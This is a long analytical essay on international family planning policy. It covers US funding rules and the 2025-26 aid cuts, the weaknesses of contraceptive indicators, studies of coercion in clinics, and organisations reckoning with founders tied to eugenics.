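Brown and Hardee try to reconcile the two positions in their 2024 article. They blame later readers of the Cairo agreement for dropping the subject of population. In their view, national policies still pursue both slower population growth and individual rights, while international bodies avoid talking about population.

Brown and Hardee's examples are mostly about climate. In 2022 the UN's climate panel named population growth and income per head as the two strongest drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels over the previous decade. According to Brown and Hardee, this finding disappeared from the summary for policymakers. At the 2021 climate conference, Malawi's forestry minister called for attention to gender and population growth, but the summit barely discussed population. Brown and Hardee add that the loudest objections tend to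 come from rich countries and that African voices are underrepresented.

Critics reply that blaming environmental damage on fertility draws attention away from the real causes, including overconsumption and the unequal distribution of resources. In 2021 the IPPF warned that proposals to solve environmental problems by curbing women's fertility have a long and dangerous history. The critics have the stronger argument on climate, because the fastest-growing populations are mostly in countries with very low emissions per person. Population growth matters more directly to a government like Malawi's, which has to find classrooms, land and water for the additional people.

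Brown and Hardee are right about the Cairo text, but their article leaves out how policies are implemented. They therefore do not show that talking about population again would bring in money, or that officials could talk about it without pressing health workers for results. In 2019 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke of a "population explosion" while India's clinics still relied on paid sterilisation. Brown and Hardee themselves cite his speech as a reason to watch over rights.

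### The Mexico City Policy

Neither argument did much to protect family planning from the American dispute over abortion. At the 1984 population conference in Mexico City, the Reagan administration announced that it would stop funding foreign organisations that "perform or actively promote abortion as a method of family planning". KFF's explainer *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, since updated) describes how the rule works.

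American law had banned the use of aid money for abortions since 1973. The new policy also restricted how recipients used money from other sources. Suppose an organisation in South Africa, where abortion is legal, runs contraceptive clinics with an American grant and advises women about abortion with a Dutch one. It could previously do both by keeping the grants in separate accounts, but under the policy it has to give up either the abortion advice or the American money. Opponents call the policy the "global gag rule" because it also forbids referrals, public information and lobbying for legal abortion. It makes exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the woman's life, and for treating complications after an abortion.

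The Cairo compromise on abortion did nothing to settle the American argument, because both sides could quote it.

The policy has been in force for 23 of the past 42 years. It originally applied only to family planning aid, worth $300 million to $600 million a year. In 2017 President Trump extended it to most health aid, about $7.3 billion. In January 2026 his second administration extended it again, to most non-military foreign aid. KFF estimates that up to $39.8 billion is now subject to the rules. They also restrict work on diversity and gender identity, and they cover American charities, international organisations and, in some cases, foreign governments. Under the new version, a health worker may not tell a pregnant woman where to get a safe, legal abortion, even if she has already decided to have one and asks.

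### Kemp-Kasten and UNFPA

The Kemp-Kasten amendment, which Congress first passed in 1985, bars American money from any organisation that, in the president's judgement, "supports or participates in the management of" a programme of coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation. Congress wrote it with UNFPA's work in China in mind, and presidents have never applied it to any other organisation. According to KFF's *UNFPA Funding and Kemp-Kasten* (2017, since updated), presidents have used it to withhold money from UNFPA in 20 of 41 fiscal years.

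| President | Mexico City Policy | American money for UNFPA |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan and George H. W. Bush | In force from 1985 | Withheld |
| Clinton | Rescinded, though Congress restored a version for one year | Paid in most years |
| George W. Bush | Reinstated | Paid in the first year, then withheld |
| Obama | Rescinded | Paid |
| Trump, first term | Reinstated and extended to health aid | Withheld |
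| Biden | Rescinded | Paid |
| Trump, second term | Reinstated and extended to most aid | Withheld |

The word "supports" in the amendment is vague. In 2017 the Trump administration conceded that it had "no evidence that UNFPA directly engages in coercive abortions" or involuntary sterilisations in China, but it withheld the money because UNFPA worked with the Chinese family planning commission. Under this interpretation of "supports", even UNFPA's work in its pilot counties, where Chinese officials had agreed to lift their quotas, could count as support for coercion.

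The administration invoked the amendment again in May 2025. UNFPA called the claims about its work in China unfounded and long disproven, according to Global Issues' *UNFPA calls on US to reconsider ban on future funding* (2025). The law's principle is legitimate, and the abuses in Xinjiang show that it is still needed. But decisions about whether to invoke the law have followed the president's party so closely that the evidence about UNFPA can hardly be the deciding factor.

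In 2024 the United States was UNFPA's biggest donor and gave $231.8 million, or 17 per cent of all contributions. Congress usually requires the government to spend any money withheld from UNFPA's core budget on other family planning and maternal health work. In 2025, at the president's request, Congress cancelled that money instead.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration stopped paying for family planning aid, which earlier Republican presidents had restricted but had all continued to fund. It froze foreign aid in January 2025 and then dissolved USAID, which had run most American family planning work abroad. A waiver allowed some life-saving programmes to continue, but the State Department expressly excluded family planning. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025) counts 233 American health awards that included family planning or reproductive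 health, of which the government terminated 85 per cent. Contraceptives worth millions of dollars expired while officials considered whether to burn them or give them to another distributor.

Donor governments gave $775 million for family planning in 2025, down 43 per cent from $1.36 billion the year before. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025* (2026) calls this the largest drop and the lowest level since KFF began tracking the funding in 2012. EconoTimes' *Global Family-Planning Aid Fell 43% as U.S. Support Slumped in 2025* (2026) gives the sums by country. American funding fell from about $580 million to $24 million, accounting for roughly 95 per cent of the decline. The Netherlands, with $177 million, became the largest donor, just ahead of the United Kingdom. Only Norway gave more than in 2024.

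Other health aid also fell, but by less. Donor funding for HIV fell by 25 per cent in 2025, to $6.2 billion, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected that aid for reproductive health would fall by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2026, more than aid for any other part of health it tracks. PMNCH, a partnership for maternal and child health, cites this projection in *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026).

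The Cairo agreement had tied contraception to maternal health, partly in the hope that each would strengthen the case for the other. The Trump administration separated them again. A State Department spokesman told CNN that the government was focusing on "life-saving care", in which he included maternal and child health. But contraception also saves lives, by preventing dangerous pregnancies. The Guttmacher Institute estimated that American family planning aid prevented 34,000 maternal deaths in 2024, while the US government's own estimate for 2023 was 14,000. The gap shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions, but even by the lower one, the aid saved thousands of lives.

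An appeal to population growth would probably not have protected the funding either. Reagan's delegation dismissed that argument in 1984, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in May 2025 that the United States would not be in the family planning business globally.

Congress again set aside $607.5 million for family planning for 2026, including UNFPA's share, rather than agree to end the aid permanently. CNN's *The Trump administration is diverting billions in health funding* (2026) reported in November that the administration planned to redirect or withhold about $605 million of this money, and to spend tens of millions on the energy security of American partners. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and could try to force the administration to spend the money as intended.

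### The new private funders

Private donors are now trying to fill part of the gap, and they have revived the finance minister's argument. Shyami de Silva, writing for Think Global Health in November 2026, describes established foundations and newcomers who stress the economic returns of family planning for individuals and societies.

Some of the newcomers may be people who made fortunes in artificial intelligence. IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026), an article in a global health newsletter, reports that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, and that observers expect this to bring tens of billions of dollars to charity. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Many prospective donors are drawn to effective altruism, a movement that directs donations where evidence suggests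 they will do the most good.

Nobody knows yet how much of this money will go to contraception. A large share would not be needed to make a difference, since a $12 billion fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would roughly replace what the United States used to give. Donors who compare charities by measured results also have a good record of asking whether a programme works, which Indian officials in the 1960s rarely asked about their sterilisation camps.

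De Silva worries that such donors will favour results they can easily count, such as the number of women who start using a method, which can lead to pressure on women to accept one. At the International Conference on Family Planning in Bogotá in November 2025, the first since the end of USAID, she found participants discussing how to do more with less and show progress with measures of efficiency. She recommends that new funders also measure whether women got what they needed and preferred.

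The end of American funding has made the worry more pressing because it also removed a safeguard. No American law requires a private foundation that takes over a clinic from USAID to keep the Tiahrt amendment's ban on quotas and incentives.

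## How family planning programmes measure success

Organisations can stop talking about population growth and still judge their work by figures that planners once used to slow it. Sinding's 1993 formula converted a target for births directly into a target for contraceptive use. A manager who has to show more users every year is therefore also working towards fewer births, even if the strategy mentions only women's rights. This is harmless as long as the new users want contraception, but the common indicators don't measure whether they do.

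### What the common indicators count

The simplest indicator is the modern contraceptive prevalence rate:

prevalence = women using a modern method ÷ all women aged 15 to 49

Modern methods include sterilisation, implants, IUDs, injections, pills and condoms, but not withdrawal. *Mapping heterogeneity in family planning indicators in Burkina Faso, Kenya, and Nigeria* puts the rate of modern contraceptive use in Burkina Faso at 27.9 per cent in 2020. The rate does not measure what women want. A woman trying for a baby is counted as a non-user, just like a woman whose clinic has run out of pills. A woman whose nurse refuses to remove her implant is counted as a user, along with women who are happy with their method.

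Unmet need brings in women's wishes about pregnancy:

unmet need = women who could conceive, want to avoid or delay pregnancy and use no modern method ÷ all women aged 15 to 49

In Burkina Faso, use of modern methods was 27.9 per cent and unmet need was 20.8 per cent. Modern methods therefore met 27.9 ÷ (27.9 + 20.8), or 57.3 per cent, of the total need. The United Nations uses this share to judge progress on family planning under its Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

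*Assessing the Suitability of Unmet Need as a Proxy for Access* (Senderowicz, Bullington and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often read unmet need as a lack of access or a frustrated wish for contraception, although the formula uses only pregnancy intentions and current contraceptive use. A woman may want neither a pregnancy nor a contraceptive, perhaps because her husband works in another city or because hormones gave her headaches. The formula also counts every contraceptive user as having her need met, so a woman who wants to stop using contraception still improves the figure.

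Gausman, Saggurti and colleagues (2025), in *[Un]met Need and [Un]wanted Family Planning*, tested how much this matters. In 2020 and 2021 they interviewed 4,794 women in Argentina, Ghana and India, asking the standard survey questions about future children and also whether each woman wanted to be using contraception now. The table uses both measures to classify the 1,929 women with complete answers.

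| Group | Inferred from wish for pregnancy | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Use contraception and want it | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| Use it but do not want it | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Do not use it but want or "need" it | 33.4% | 11.5% |
| Do not use it and do not want it | 12.3% | 34.2% |

Asking women directly cut measured unmet need by about two thirds. The gap would probably have been smaller with the usual formula, because it counts women who want to wait at least two years for a child, while Gausman and colleagues used a cut-off of nine months. The direct answer is also not always the better guide for a health ministry. A woman who refuses contraception because a neighbour told her it causes infertility has a clear preference, but she may need accurate information. Gausman and colleagues sensibly suggest using both measures.

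The third indicator, additional users, is a difference between two years:

additional users = users in the later year − users in the base year

The number of contraceptive users is prevalence multiplied by the number of women, so it grows with the population. If a country's women of reproductive age increase from 1 million to 1.2 million while prevalence stays at 20 per cent, the government can report 40,000 additional users, although women are no more likely to use contraception. The indicator also does not measure whether any of the 40,000 wanted contraception or would like to stop using it.

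Many programmes also report couple-years of protection, an estimate of how long the contraceptives a clinic provides will prevent pregnancy. Under USAID's conversion factors, a five-year implant counts as 3.8 years and an injection as a quarter of a year. A nurse can therefore raise her clinic's total much faster by fitting implants than by giving injections. The implant factor already allows for average early removals, so removing an implant neither lowers the total nor adds to it.

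### An invented example

Suppose a district has 1,000 women of reproductive age, and a donor asks its clinics to recruit more contraceptive users. The clinics open on more days, and 40 women who had wanted contraception get it. Nurses also press new mothers to accept implants and refuse to remove them, which adds 80 users who do not want the method. These figures and those in the table are invented.

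| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Want contraception and use it | 250 | 290 |
| Want it but have none | 150 | 110 |
| Use it but do not want it | 20 | 100 |
| Do not want it and use none | 580 | 500 |
| Prevalence | 27% | 39% |
| Unmet need, by the survey formula | 30% | 18% |
| Share of need met | 47% | 68% |
| Women who have what they want | 830 | 790 |

The figures for unmet need are based on the assumption that 300 non-users wanted to avoid pregnancy at the start, and that half of them wanted contraception. The nurses helped 40 women in that half to get it, and pressed 80 women in the other half into using it. The district can report 120 additional users, higher contraceptive prevalence and less unmet need, even though 40 fewer women have what they want.

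Leigh Senderowicz, who criticises unmet need as a measure, has proposed judging programmes by contraceptive autonomy instead. A woman has it if she knows the methods and their side effects (informed choice), can get a wide range of them (full choice), and nobody pressures her to use or refuse one (free choice). A woman who declines contraception under these conditions counts as a success.

In the invented district, suppose 400 of the 830 women who had what they wanted at the start had also made an informed, full and free choice. After the campaign, only 350 had, because nurses now recommended implants without mentioning the side effects. The autonomy score would fall from 40 to 35 per cent. The 80 unwilling users would not help a manager who had to raise this score.

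EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, describes two formulas for scoring the index, "all or nothing" and "shades of gray". A woman who freely chose her implant and knew its side effects, but whose clinic stocked only two methods, scores nothing under the first formula and gets partial credit under the second. Senderowicz, Bullington and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to measure autonomy, in a survey of 3,929 women reported in *Measuring Contraceptive Autonomy at Two Sites in Burkina Faso*. Autonomy levels were low when a woman had to meet all three conditions, according to *The State of Person‐Centered Measurement for Family Planning Need and Use*, a 2025 review of such measures.

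### The London summit and FP2020

In July 2012 the British government and the Gates Foundation hosted a summit on family planning in London. Governments and donors there agreed to reach 120 million additional users of modern contraception in 69 of the world's poorest countries by 2020, raising the total from about 260 million to 380 million. They set up a partnership, Family Planning 2020 (FP2020), to pursue the goal.

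Many of the 69 governments set their own goals. Rwanda aimed for a modern contraceptive prevalence of 70 per cent by 2020, and nine French-speaking West African countries together aimed for 2.2 million additional users. Ghana still had an openly demographic goal of cutting births per woman from 5.5 to 3.0 between 1990 and 2020.

FP2020 declared that all contraceptive use had to be voluntary. From 2013 to 2015, its working group on rights and empowerment wrote principles for pursuing its numerical goals. FP2020 also adopted some indicators of informed choice and quality, but collected them in only some of the 69 countries. Governments therefore had to report how many users they had gained, but many did not have to report how those women had made their choice.

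By 2020 the countries had about 320 million users, a gain of 60 million, which was half the increase pledged at the summit. FP2020's successor, FP2030, set no new global target, and each government makes its own commitments.

Senderowicz and Nandagiri see the 120 million goal as a return of the old quotas for contraceptive "acceptors". They also quote participants at a 2015 FP2020 workshop, who urged the field to "take real leadership on population dynamics" while respecting rights. The quote is fair evidence that some people in FP2020 still cared about population growth. The goal is weaker evidence, because someone who cared only about women's wishes could also have set it. Surveys at the time put unmet need in developing countries at over 200 million women, and even if only a minority of them wanted contraception, that was still many women to serve.

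### Reports from clinics

*I was obligated to accept* (Senderowicz, 2019) examines what such goals meant in clinics. In 2017, Senderowicz and her team interviewed 49 women and three health administrators at an urban and a rural site in a sub-Saharan country that took part in FP2020. Family planning organisations had praised the country's programme as a model. Senderowicz does not name the country because she did not want the programme to lose funding.

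One administrator explained that national targets became targets for districts and then for clinics, so that "there is a certain quota". He said he did not punish clinics that fell short, but supervisors compared clinics' results and staff could win small prizes such as T-shirts. Some clinic registers had no space to record a woman who had received advice and declined a method, so nurses got no credit for those conversations.

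Clinics had told most of the women only about pills, injections and implants. Health workers told a woman who had given birth by caesarean that she had to use injections, which is not accepted medical advice. A midwife persuaded another woman, who wanted a baby, to continue her injections by warning that her husband might throw her out if she got pregnant. Some women avoided the check-up 45 days after childbirth because they expected the same pressure. An 18-year-old said staff had given her HIV-positive sister-in-law an implant without telling her, and had then told the father-in-law.

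Senderowicz calls pressure to use contraception "upward coercion" and obstacles to getting it "downward coercion". Only one of the 49 women in the study described downward coercion by a health worker. A nurse had refused her contraception because she had too few children. This was surprising because researchers had long worried about clinics turning away young and unmarried women.

Senderowicz chose a varied group of women to interview, so the interviews cannot show how common their experiences were. They are better evidence of how targets reached clinics than of why individual nurses behaved as they did. The staff who fitted the implant in the woman with HIV said another pregnancy could kill her. In *'When they force a woman, it's to save her life'* (2025), Senderowicz asks how eugenic ideas might persist in current programmes. This case suggests one way, since staff decided that a woman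 with a certain condition should have no more children. But they may have had no eugenic motive and mistakenly believed they were saving her life.

Senderowicz and Kolenda (2022), in *She told me no, that you cannot change*, looked more closely at refusals to remove implants. They used 17 focus groups with 146 women in the capital and rural communities of an unnamed FP2020 country. Nurses there often treated the five years for which an implant works as the minimum time a woman had to keep it. They gave several reasons for refusing:

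- Early removal was dangerous.
- It wasted a device that still worked.
- They wanted to treat the side effects first.
- Removal cost more than insertion.

Wanting to stop was often not enough, so some women collected medical evidence or enlisted relatives to make their case.

Even without a target to meet, a nurse in a poor clinic, where people use everything until it wears out, may object to removing an implant early because it wastes three years of contraception. Donors nonetheless had a financial interest in implants. The Gates Foundation had guaranteed manufacturers a minimum volume of sales in return for lower prices. The deal made a popular method affordable for many more clinics, but it committed buyers to a large number of implants before anyone knew how many women would want them.

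### How common is contraceptive coercion?

Surveys suggest that providers occasionally refuse outright to remove an implant. In *What Goes In Must Come Out*, Callahan, Lebetkin and colleagues (2020) surveyed women in Ghana who had tried to have an implant removed. Just over a tenth said a provider had at some point refused, and about a fifth of those who used public clinics said they had kept the implant because a provider advised them to. About seven in ten still described the experience as easy. In *Ensuring sufficient service capacity for removals of long-acting reversible contraceptives*, 58 per cent of 55 providers in Senegal said they had at some time advised a client seeking removal to keep her implant.

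A more recent survey in Kisumu, Kenya, found fewer failed attempts. *Barriers to contraceptive implant removal among current and prior implant users* (2025) reports that 12 of 518 current users, or 2 per cent, had tried and failed to get a removal in the previous year. Most of the 518 may never have asked for one, so this figure does not measure the chance that a woman who asks will be turned away. Cost was the most common reason for failure. When they got the implant, 39 per cent of the users had received no information about removal. The same share thought removal would be very difficult, which may have kept some of them from asking.

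Estimates of unwanted contraceptive use are also low. Gausman and colleagues found that 53 women, or 2.6 per cent of the users they interviewed, did not want to be using contraception. The most common reason was that they had sex too rarely to need it, which does not suggest coercion. In India, however, ten of the 19 unwilling users had an IUD or implant, compared with 12 per cent of willing users. Women who need a clinic's help to stop may find it harder to do so if they change their minds. The numbers are too small to show whether anyone refused to remove these women's devices.

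In the United States, *Healthcare Provider-Based Contraceptive Coercion* (2024) reports a much higher figure. Among 1,197 people who had discussed contraception with a health worker, 18 per cent had experienced coercion the last time they did so, and 42 per cent at some point in their lives. *Patient Preferences or Provider Pressure?* (2025), which uses the same survey, finds that pressure to use contraception was more than three times as common as pressure not to (15.3 against 4.3 per cent). The researchers deliberately included many people from minority groups, so these are not national rates.

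The gap between 2 per cent and 18 per cent comes largely from the questions asked. A woman who felt pressured but refused, or who gave in and was later glad she did, does not count as an unwilling user. Researchers also disagree about what coercion means. Senderowicz's definition does not require bad intent and can include a limited choice of methods. Karen Hardee and other specialists prefer to limit the term to force, violence, intimidation or manipulation, because a broad definition "could incriminate all family planning programs". Their objection is reasonable when assigning blame, since a clinic that has run out of IUDs has not threatened anyone, but Senderowicz's definition is more useful for finding out what patients lack.

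### Fish and families at Lake Victoria

From 2011 to 2017 the American organisation Pathfinder International ran a project in Kenya and Uganda that combined family planning with fisheries management. The Packard and MacArthur foundations and USAID paid for most of it. According to Knowledge SUCCESS (2022), which shares lessons among family planning workers, Pathfinder combined the two because people around Lake Victoria were poor, often short of food and far from health services, while the fish and forests they relied on were declining.

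Pathfinder International's *Scaling-Up the Population, Health, and Environment Approach in the Lake Victoria Basin* (2018) presents the supporters' case. The number of new contraceptive users per quarter rose from 263 to 3,369 in Uganda within six months, and from 102 to 485 in Kenya within two years. Ugandan clinics went from offering four methods to eight. More young mothers gave birth in clinics, local groups marked out 16 fish breeding grounds and patrolled against illegal fishing, and women learned to make and sell fuel-saving stoves. Pathfinder attributes the increase in new users to unmet demand. It did not treat a later fall in uptake in Uganda as a failure, suggesting that most women who wanted a long-acting method already had one.

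Senderowicz and Nandagiri call the project neo-Malthusian. They argue that it blamed the shortage of fish on the fertility of poor Black women and ignored fertiliser run-off, industrial pollution and the invasive water hyacinth. They describe no case of project staff pressuring a woman to use contraception, so their objection is to the project's explanation of the shortage rather than its treatment of patients.

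*Does Doing More Result in Doing Better?* (Sellers 2018) gives each side some support. Sellers attributes the decline in fish to overfishing, introduced species, water hyacinth and nutrient pollution, most of which have little to do with family size. A survey at the start of the project found an unmet need for contraception of 39 per cent in the Ugandan communities and 36 per cent in the Kenyan ones, but most of these women said they didn't use it because of infrequent sex or side effects. About half of all the women wanted another child. On the other hand, the women had few methods to choose from, and islanders could reach other services only by motorboat. Using interviews and focus groups from 2014, Sellers found several benefits for women, but there were no comparison communities to show what would have happened without the project.

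Better clinics were worth having regardless of their effect on fish stocks. The claim that fewer births would help the lake was much weaker over the life of the project, because a child born in 2013 would have been only four when it ended. Fishing patrols could make a difference sooner. Pathfinder also reported, as one of its results, that more people believed family planning reduces pressure on the environment. An organisation that cared only about women's choices would have no reason to track that belief, so the second aim is clearer from this indicator than from the project's description of itself.

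### The case for numerical goals

Defenders of FP2020 can answer that a global goal is not a quota for a nurse, and governments drew the same distinction in paragraph 7.12 of the Cairo agreement. The distinction is sound, but people at every level have to maintain it. In the country Senderowicz studied, the national goal reached clinics as a quota, much as birth-rate goals had in India, though apparently without the loss of pay that Indian workers faced. The absence of that penalty may help explain why the women mostly described biased advice and refusals to remove their contraceptives rather than police raids.

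Numerical goals can also be defended on practical grounds. Ministries cannot order implants without estimating how many women will want them, and donors rarely fund programmes that cannot show results. Family planning aid recovered after the London summit, though the political attention the summit brought may explain part of the recovery. With American funding nearly gone, health ministers have even more reason to offer donors a simple figure.

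This is a good argument for setting a numerical target, but it does not show that the target has to be a number of users. FP2020 could have promised that a certain share of clinics would stock five contraceptive methods and remove implants on request. That goal would have been harder to sum up in a slogan, but staff could have met it without persuading reluctant women to use contraception.

### Proposals for better measures

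Hellwig and Barros (2026), in *Rethinking family planning success metrics*, compare the alternatives that researchers have tested. The autonomy measure from Burkina Faso requires 17 questions, and a scale developed in Nigeria and Uganda to measure women's agency in contraceptive decisions requires 15. National surveys are already long, and the questions may not mean the same thing in every language. Hellwig and Barros doubt that governments will use either measure on a large scale soon.

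They consider a simpler measure, preference-aligned fertility management, more realistic. It takes only a few questions to find out whether a woman's use or non-use of contraception matches what she currently wants. In the invented district, the measure would be 83 per cent before the campaign and 79 per cent after.

The simple measure's weakness is that it counts women's preferences regardless of how they formed them. Senderowicz interviewed a student whose implant caused her pain and whose clinic refused to remove it. She was grateful, because "the health workers know better than we do". Depending on when an interviewer asked, the simple measure might record her as having what she wants. The autonomy measure is more likely to detect the refusal, but her answer also shows why outsiders should be careful about overruling what women say about their own lives.

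Rothschild, Brown and Drake (2021), in *Incorporating Method Dissatisfaction into Unmet Need for Contraception*, suggest the smaller change of counting dissatisfied users as having an unmet need. This would stop programmes from claiming every user as a success. A manager could still wrongly assume that all these women needed a different contraceptive, when some might want none.

Hellwig and Barros also recommend watching which methods women use. In India in 2015, more than a fifth of modern contraceptive users under 35 with at most one child had been sterilised. In Niger, married women with more social independence were about half as likely as others to rely on injections and twice as likely to use the pill. Both patterns give a ministry reason to investigate whether women are being pressured, though neither proves it. Hellwig and Barros would also stop counting it as a failure every time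 a woman gives up a method, because good clinics make it easy to stop or switch.

The new private donors could adopt such measures more quickly than governments, since they write their own reporting rules. Think Global Health directs them to recommendations from an expert panel of the IUSSP, the international association of demographers. Some improvements would not need a survey. For example, a clinic could add two lines to its register, one for women who heard about the methods and declined, and one for women who asked for a removal, noting whether they got it that day.

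## New names, disowned founders and the stigma that remained

Many of the organisations that promoted population control still exist, and several have changed their names or disowned their founders. The table lists four well-known changes and the reasons the organisations give on their websites.

| Before | After | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC International, originally the Sterilization League of New Jersey | EngenderHealth | 2001 | A broader mission and range of services |
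| Zero Population Growth | Population Connection | 2002 | The old name put off schools, journalists and politicians after Cairo |
| Planned Parenthood's Margaret Sanger clinic in Manhattan | Manhattan Health Center | July 2020 | To reckon with Sanger's connections to eugenics |
| Marie Stopes International | MSI Reproductive Choices | November 2020 | Stopes advocated eugenics, and the new name describes the work |

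Zero Population Growth, which Paul Ehrlich helped to found in 1968, renamed itself Population Connection for practical reasons. Writing for the organisation in *Whatever Happened to “ZPG?”*, Starkey (2017) explains that after Cairo some school administrators hesitated to host its lessons and members of Congress became harder to meet. Some people thought the group wanted zero people. She writes that the new name "reopened doors", though she gives no figures, and that "Our mission never changed". The group changed only its image and did not hide its aim. Its *Our Mission and Goals* still begins by calling overpopulation a threat to the quality of life everywhere.

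The sterilisation society has had eight names. *Reproductive Imperialism* (Dowbiggin, 2006) traces them from the Sterilization League of 1937 through Birthright (1943) and the Human Betterment Association of America (1950). The society added "Voluntary Sterilization" to its name in 1962 and replaced "sterilization" with "surgical contraception" in 1984. Most of these changes came before Cairo, and the word "voluntary" reflected a real change of policy. According to EngenderHealth's *History*, board members who opposed compulsion had removed the founder, Mariann Olden, in 1948. But a voluntary programme could still be eugenic, as the Human Betterment Association's letter to Rockefeller about "morons" showed. EngenderHealth's account omits the letter and describes those years as a time of wider access for people who chose the operation.

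Tim Black, Jean Black and Phil Harvey started the organisation named after Marie Stopes, a British pioneer of family planning, in 1976 and opened their first clinic on the site of hers (MSI Reproductive Choices, 2020). When it dropped her name in 2020, it kept the initials because women recognise them as the sign of a safe service. The announcement came during a year of protests against racism, but Devex's *Marie Stopes International changes its name amid Black Lives Matter protests* reports that the board had approved the change in November 2019. The protests therefore did not cause the decision, though they may have affected how MSI explained it.

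### Silence, repudiation and defence

An organisation can also stay silent about an embarrassing founder. In September 2021 the Population Council published an update on its efforts to become antiracist that mentions neither eugenics nor Frederick Osborn, the eugenicist who was its second president. The Council may have discussed its origins elsewhere. The update reports that the Council had put its Kenya director in charge of all international programmes, given staff a say in hiring and stopped using unpaid interns. These measures probably affect the Council's work more than a paragraph about Osborn would.

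Pathfinder International, which ran the fishing and family planning project at Lake Victoria, repudiated its founder. Clarence Gamble, an heir to the Procter & Gamble fortune, started the organisation in 1957. *A Note About Our Founder Dr. Clarence Gamble* reports that an independent consultant confirmed his involvement in eugenics. The note concedes that he tried to reduce births in certain communities whether or not people there consented to his methods, and that his beliefs influenced the organisation's work into the 1970s. It does not name the communities or describe what happened to anyone in them.

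Two of Gamble's children, Walter Gamble and Judy Kahrl, thought this was too little and resigned from the board in September 2021. Devex's *2 Pathfinder board members resign over transparency concerns* quotes their complaint about "a short statement buried on its website". The statement was only one of their reasons, because they were also in a dispute with the board over the chief executive. Pathfinder has since given its records on Gamble from about 1957 to 1982 to Harvard Medical School. These are more useful than the statement because historians can now check the organisation's account of itself.

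In December 2021 the leader of EngenderHealth apologised for harm its predecessors had caused, including after Olden left. In the 1970s the association had supported lawsuits against New York hospitals that refused to sterilise women who asked for it. The lawsuits won more women access to the operation, but without safeguards, hospitals also pressured poor women and women of colour into sterilisation. A former employee recalled heated debates as late as the 1970s, after which colleagues who saw contraception as a means of population control left. Their departure is better evidence of a change of purpose than any of the eight names, though the account depends on one person's memory.

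Planned Parenthood defended Margaret Sanger for years before it changed course. Planned Parenthood of Greater New York (2020) called the removal of her name from its Manhattan clinic "a necessary and overdue step". The following April, in the New York Times' *Head of Planned Parenthood*, the national president, Alexis McGill Johnson, admitted that the organisation had excused Sanger as a product of her time. She cited Sanger's speech to the women's auxiliary of the Ku Klux Klan and her support for *Buck v. Bell*. She also wrote that Sanger backed trials of the contraceptive pill in Puerto Rico in which as many as 1,500 women did not know the drug was experimental. McGill Johnson was kinder to Sanger than Hodgson and Watkins are, writing that Sanger eventually distanced herself from the eugenics movement.

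The columnist Katha Pollitt opposed the removal in The Nation's *Canceling Margaret Sanger Only Helps Abortion Opponents*. She accepted that Sanger was a eugenicist but denied that she was a racist, pointing to her work with Black leaders such as W. E. B. Du Bois. She also noted that nobody wanted to rename Brandeis University, although Louis Brandeis had joined the majority in *Buck v. Bell*. Pollitt took the staff's own complaints more seriously. Black employees in New York said managers passed them over for promotion, and only one of the affiliate's 22 board members was Black, problems that renaming the clinic could not fix.

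Pollitt was right that abortion opponents would use the repudiation. The Daily Herald reported that Students for Life of America welcomed the removal and wanted Sanger's name taken down everywhere. A week later James, president of the conservative research institute the Heritage Foundation, argued in *Even With Removing Margaret Sanger’s Name* (2020) that Planned Parenthood was still under Sanger's influence. After McGill Johnson's article, The Christian Post's *Planned Parenthood condemns founder's tie to white supremacy* reported that activists spoke of a "fake reckoning". Two months later, a Republican congressman began his own attack by quoting McGill Johnson's article (Office of Rep. Owens, *Planned Parenthood Is The Greatest Threat To Black Lives In America*, 2021).

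This does not make the repudiation a mistake. Planned Parenthood had defended Sanger for decades, and that had not stopped opponents from accusing her of racism either. Planned Parenthood of Greater New York also said it was responding to its staff and to communities of color, and a congressman's article does not show whether the repudiation won their trust.

The local news site EV Grieve reports in *Planned Parenthood closes its Manhattan Health Center on Bleecker Street* (2025) that the renamed clinic saw its last patients at the end of October 2025, and partly blames the Trump administration's policies. Commercial Observer's *Planned Parenthood Sells Only Manhattan Clinic to Izaki Group for $38M* reports that the buyer plans luxury flats. Dropping Sanger's name could do little to soften the opposition of politicians who mainly objected to abortion.

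### The response to Paul Ehrlich's death

Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and Population Connection published three articles about him within two weeks. In the first, *Population Connection’s statement on Paul Ehrlich’s passing*, Nater (2026) thanked him for his "enormous contribution to the environmental movement" and described *The Population Bomb* as having discussed "actions that might take place to avert massive famine". This wording greatly softens Ehrlich's proposal to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children.

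The next day Nater (2026), in *Reflecting on Paul Ehrlich’s legacy*, called the book "certainly problematic" for suggesting that coercion might be necessary. She also defended Ehrlich against the charge of racism. As a student he had led sit-ins to desegregate restaurants in Kansas, and in 1977 he co-wrote a book against the idea that race determines intelligence. In 2018 he conceded that *The Population Bomb* had needed more on women's rights and a clear rejection of racism. Nater also pointed to an equation that he developed with the physicist John Holdren:

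environmental impact = population × affluence × technology

In the equation, affluence means consumption per person, and technology means the damage per unit of consumption. If people in one country consume ten times as much as people in another with the same technology, each additional person in the first country does ten times as much damage. The equation fits Ehrlich's later complaint that the world had "too many rich people". It gives no reason to start with sterilisation in India, though his argument in 1968 was mainly about famine.

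Nater (2026) conceded more in the third article, *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*. She wrote that the book had promoted coercion if voluntary methods failed, that Ehrlich expected them to fail, and that as far as the organisation knew he never publicly renounced the idea. But she spent most of the article criticising journalists for dwelling on the famines that did not happen. She argued that modern farming had fed more people but harmed forests, water and wildlife in the process. This is a fair point, but the forecast was still wrong. She concluded that environmentalists should talk less about collapse and more about the good futures they could help to bring about.

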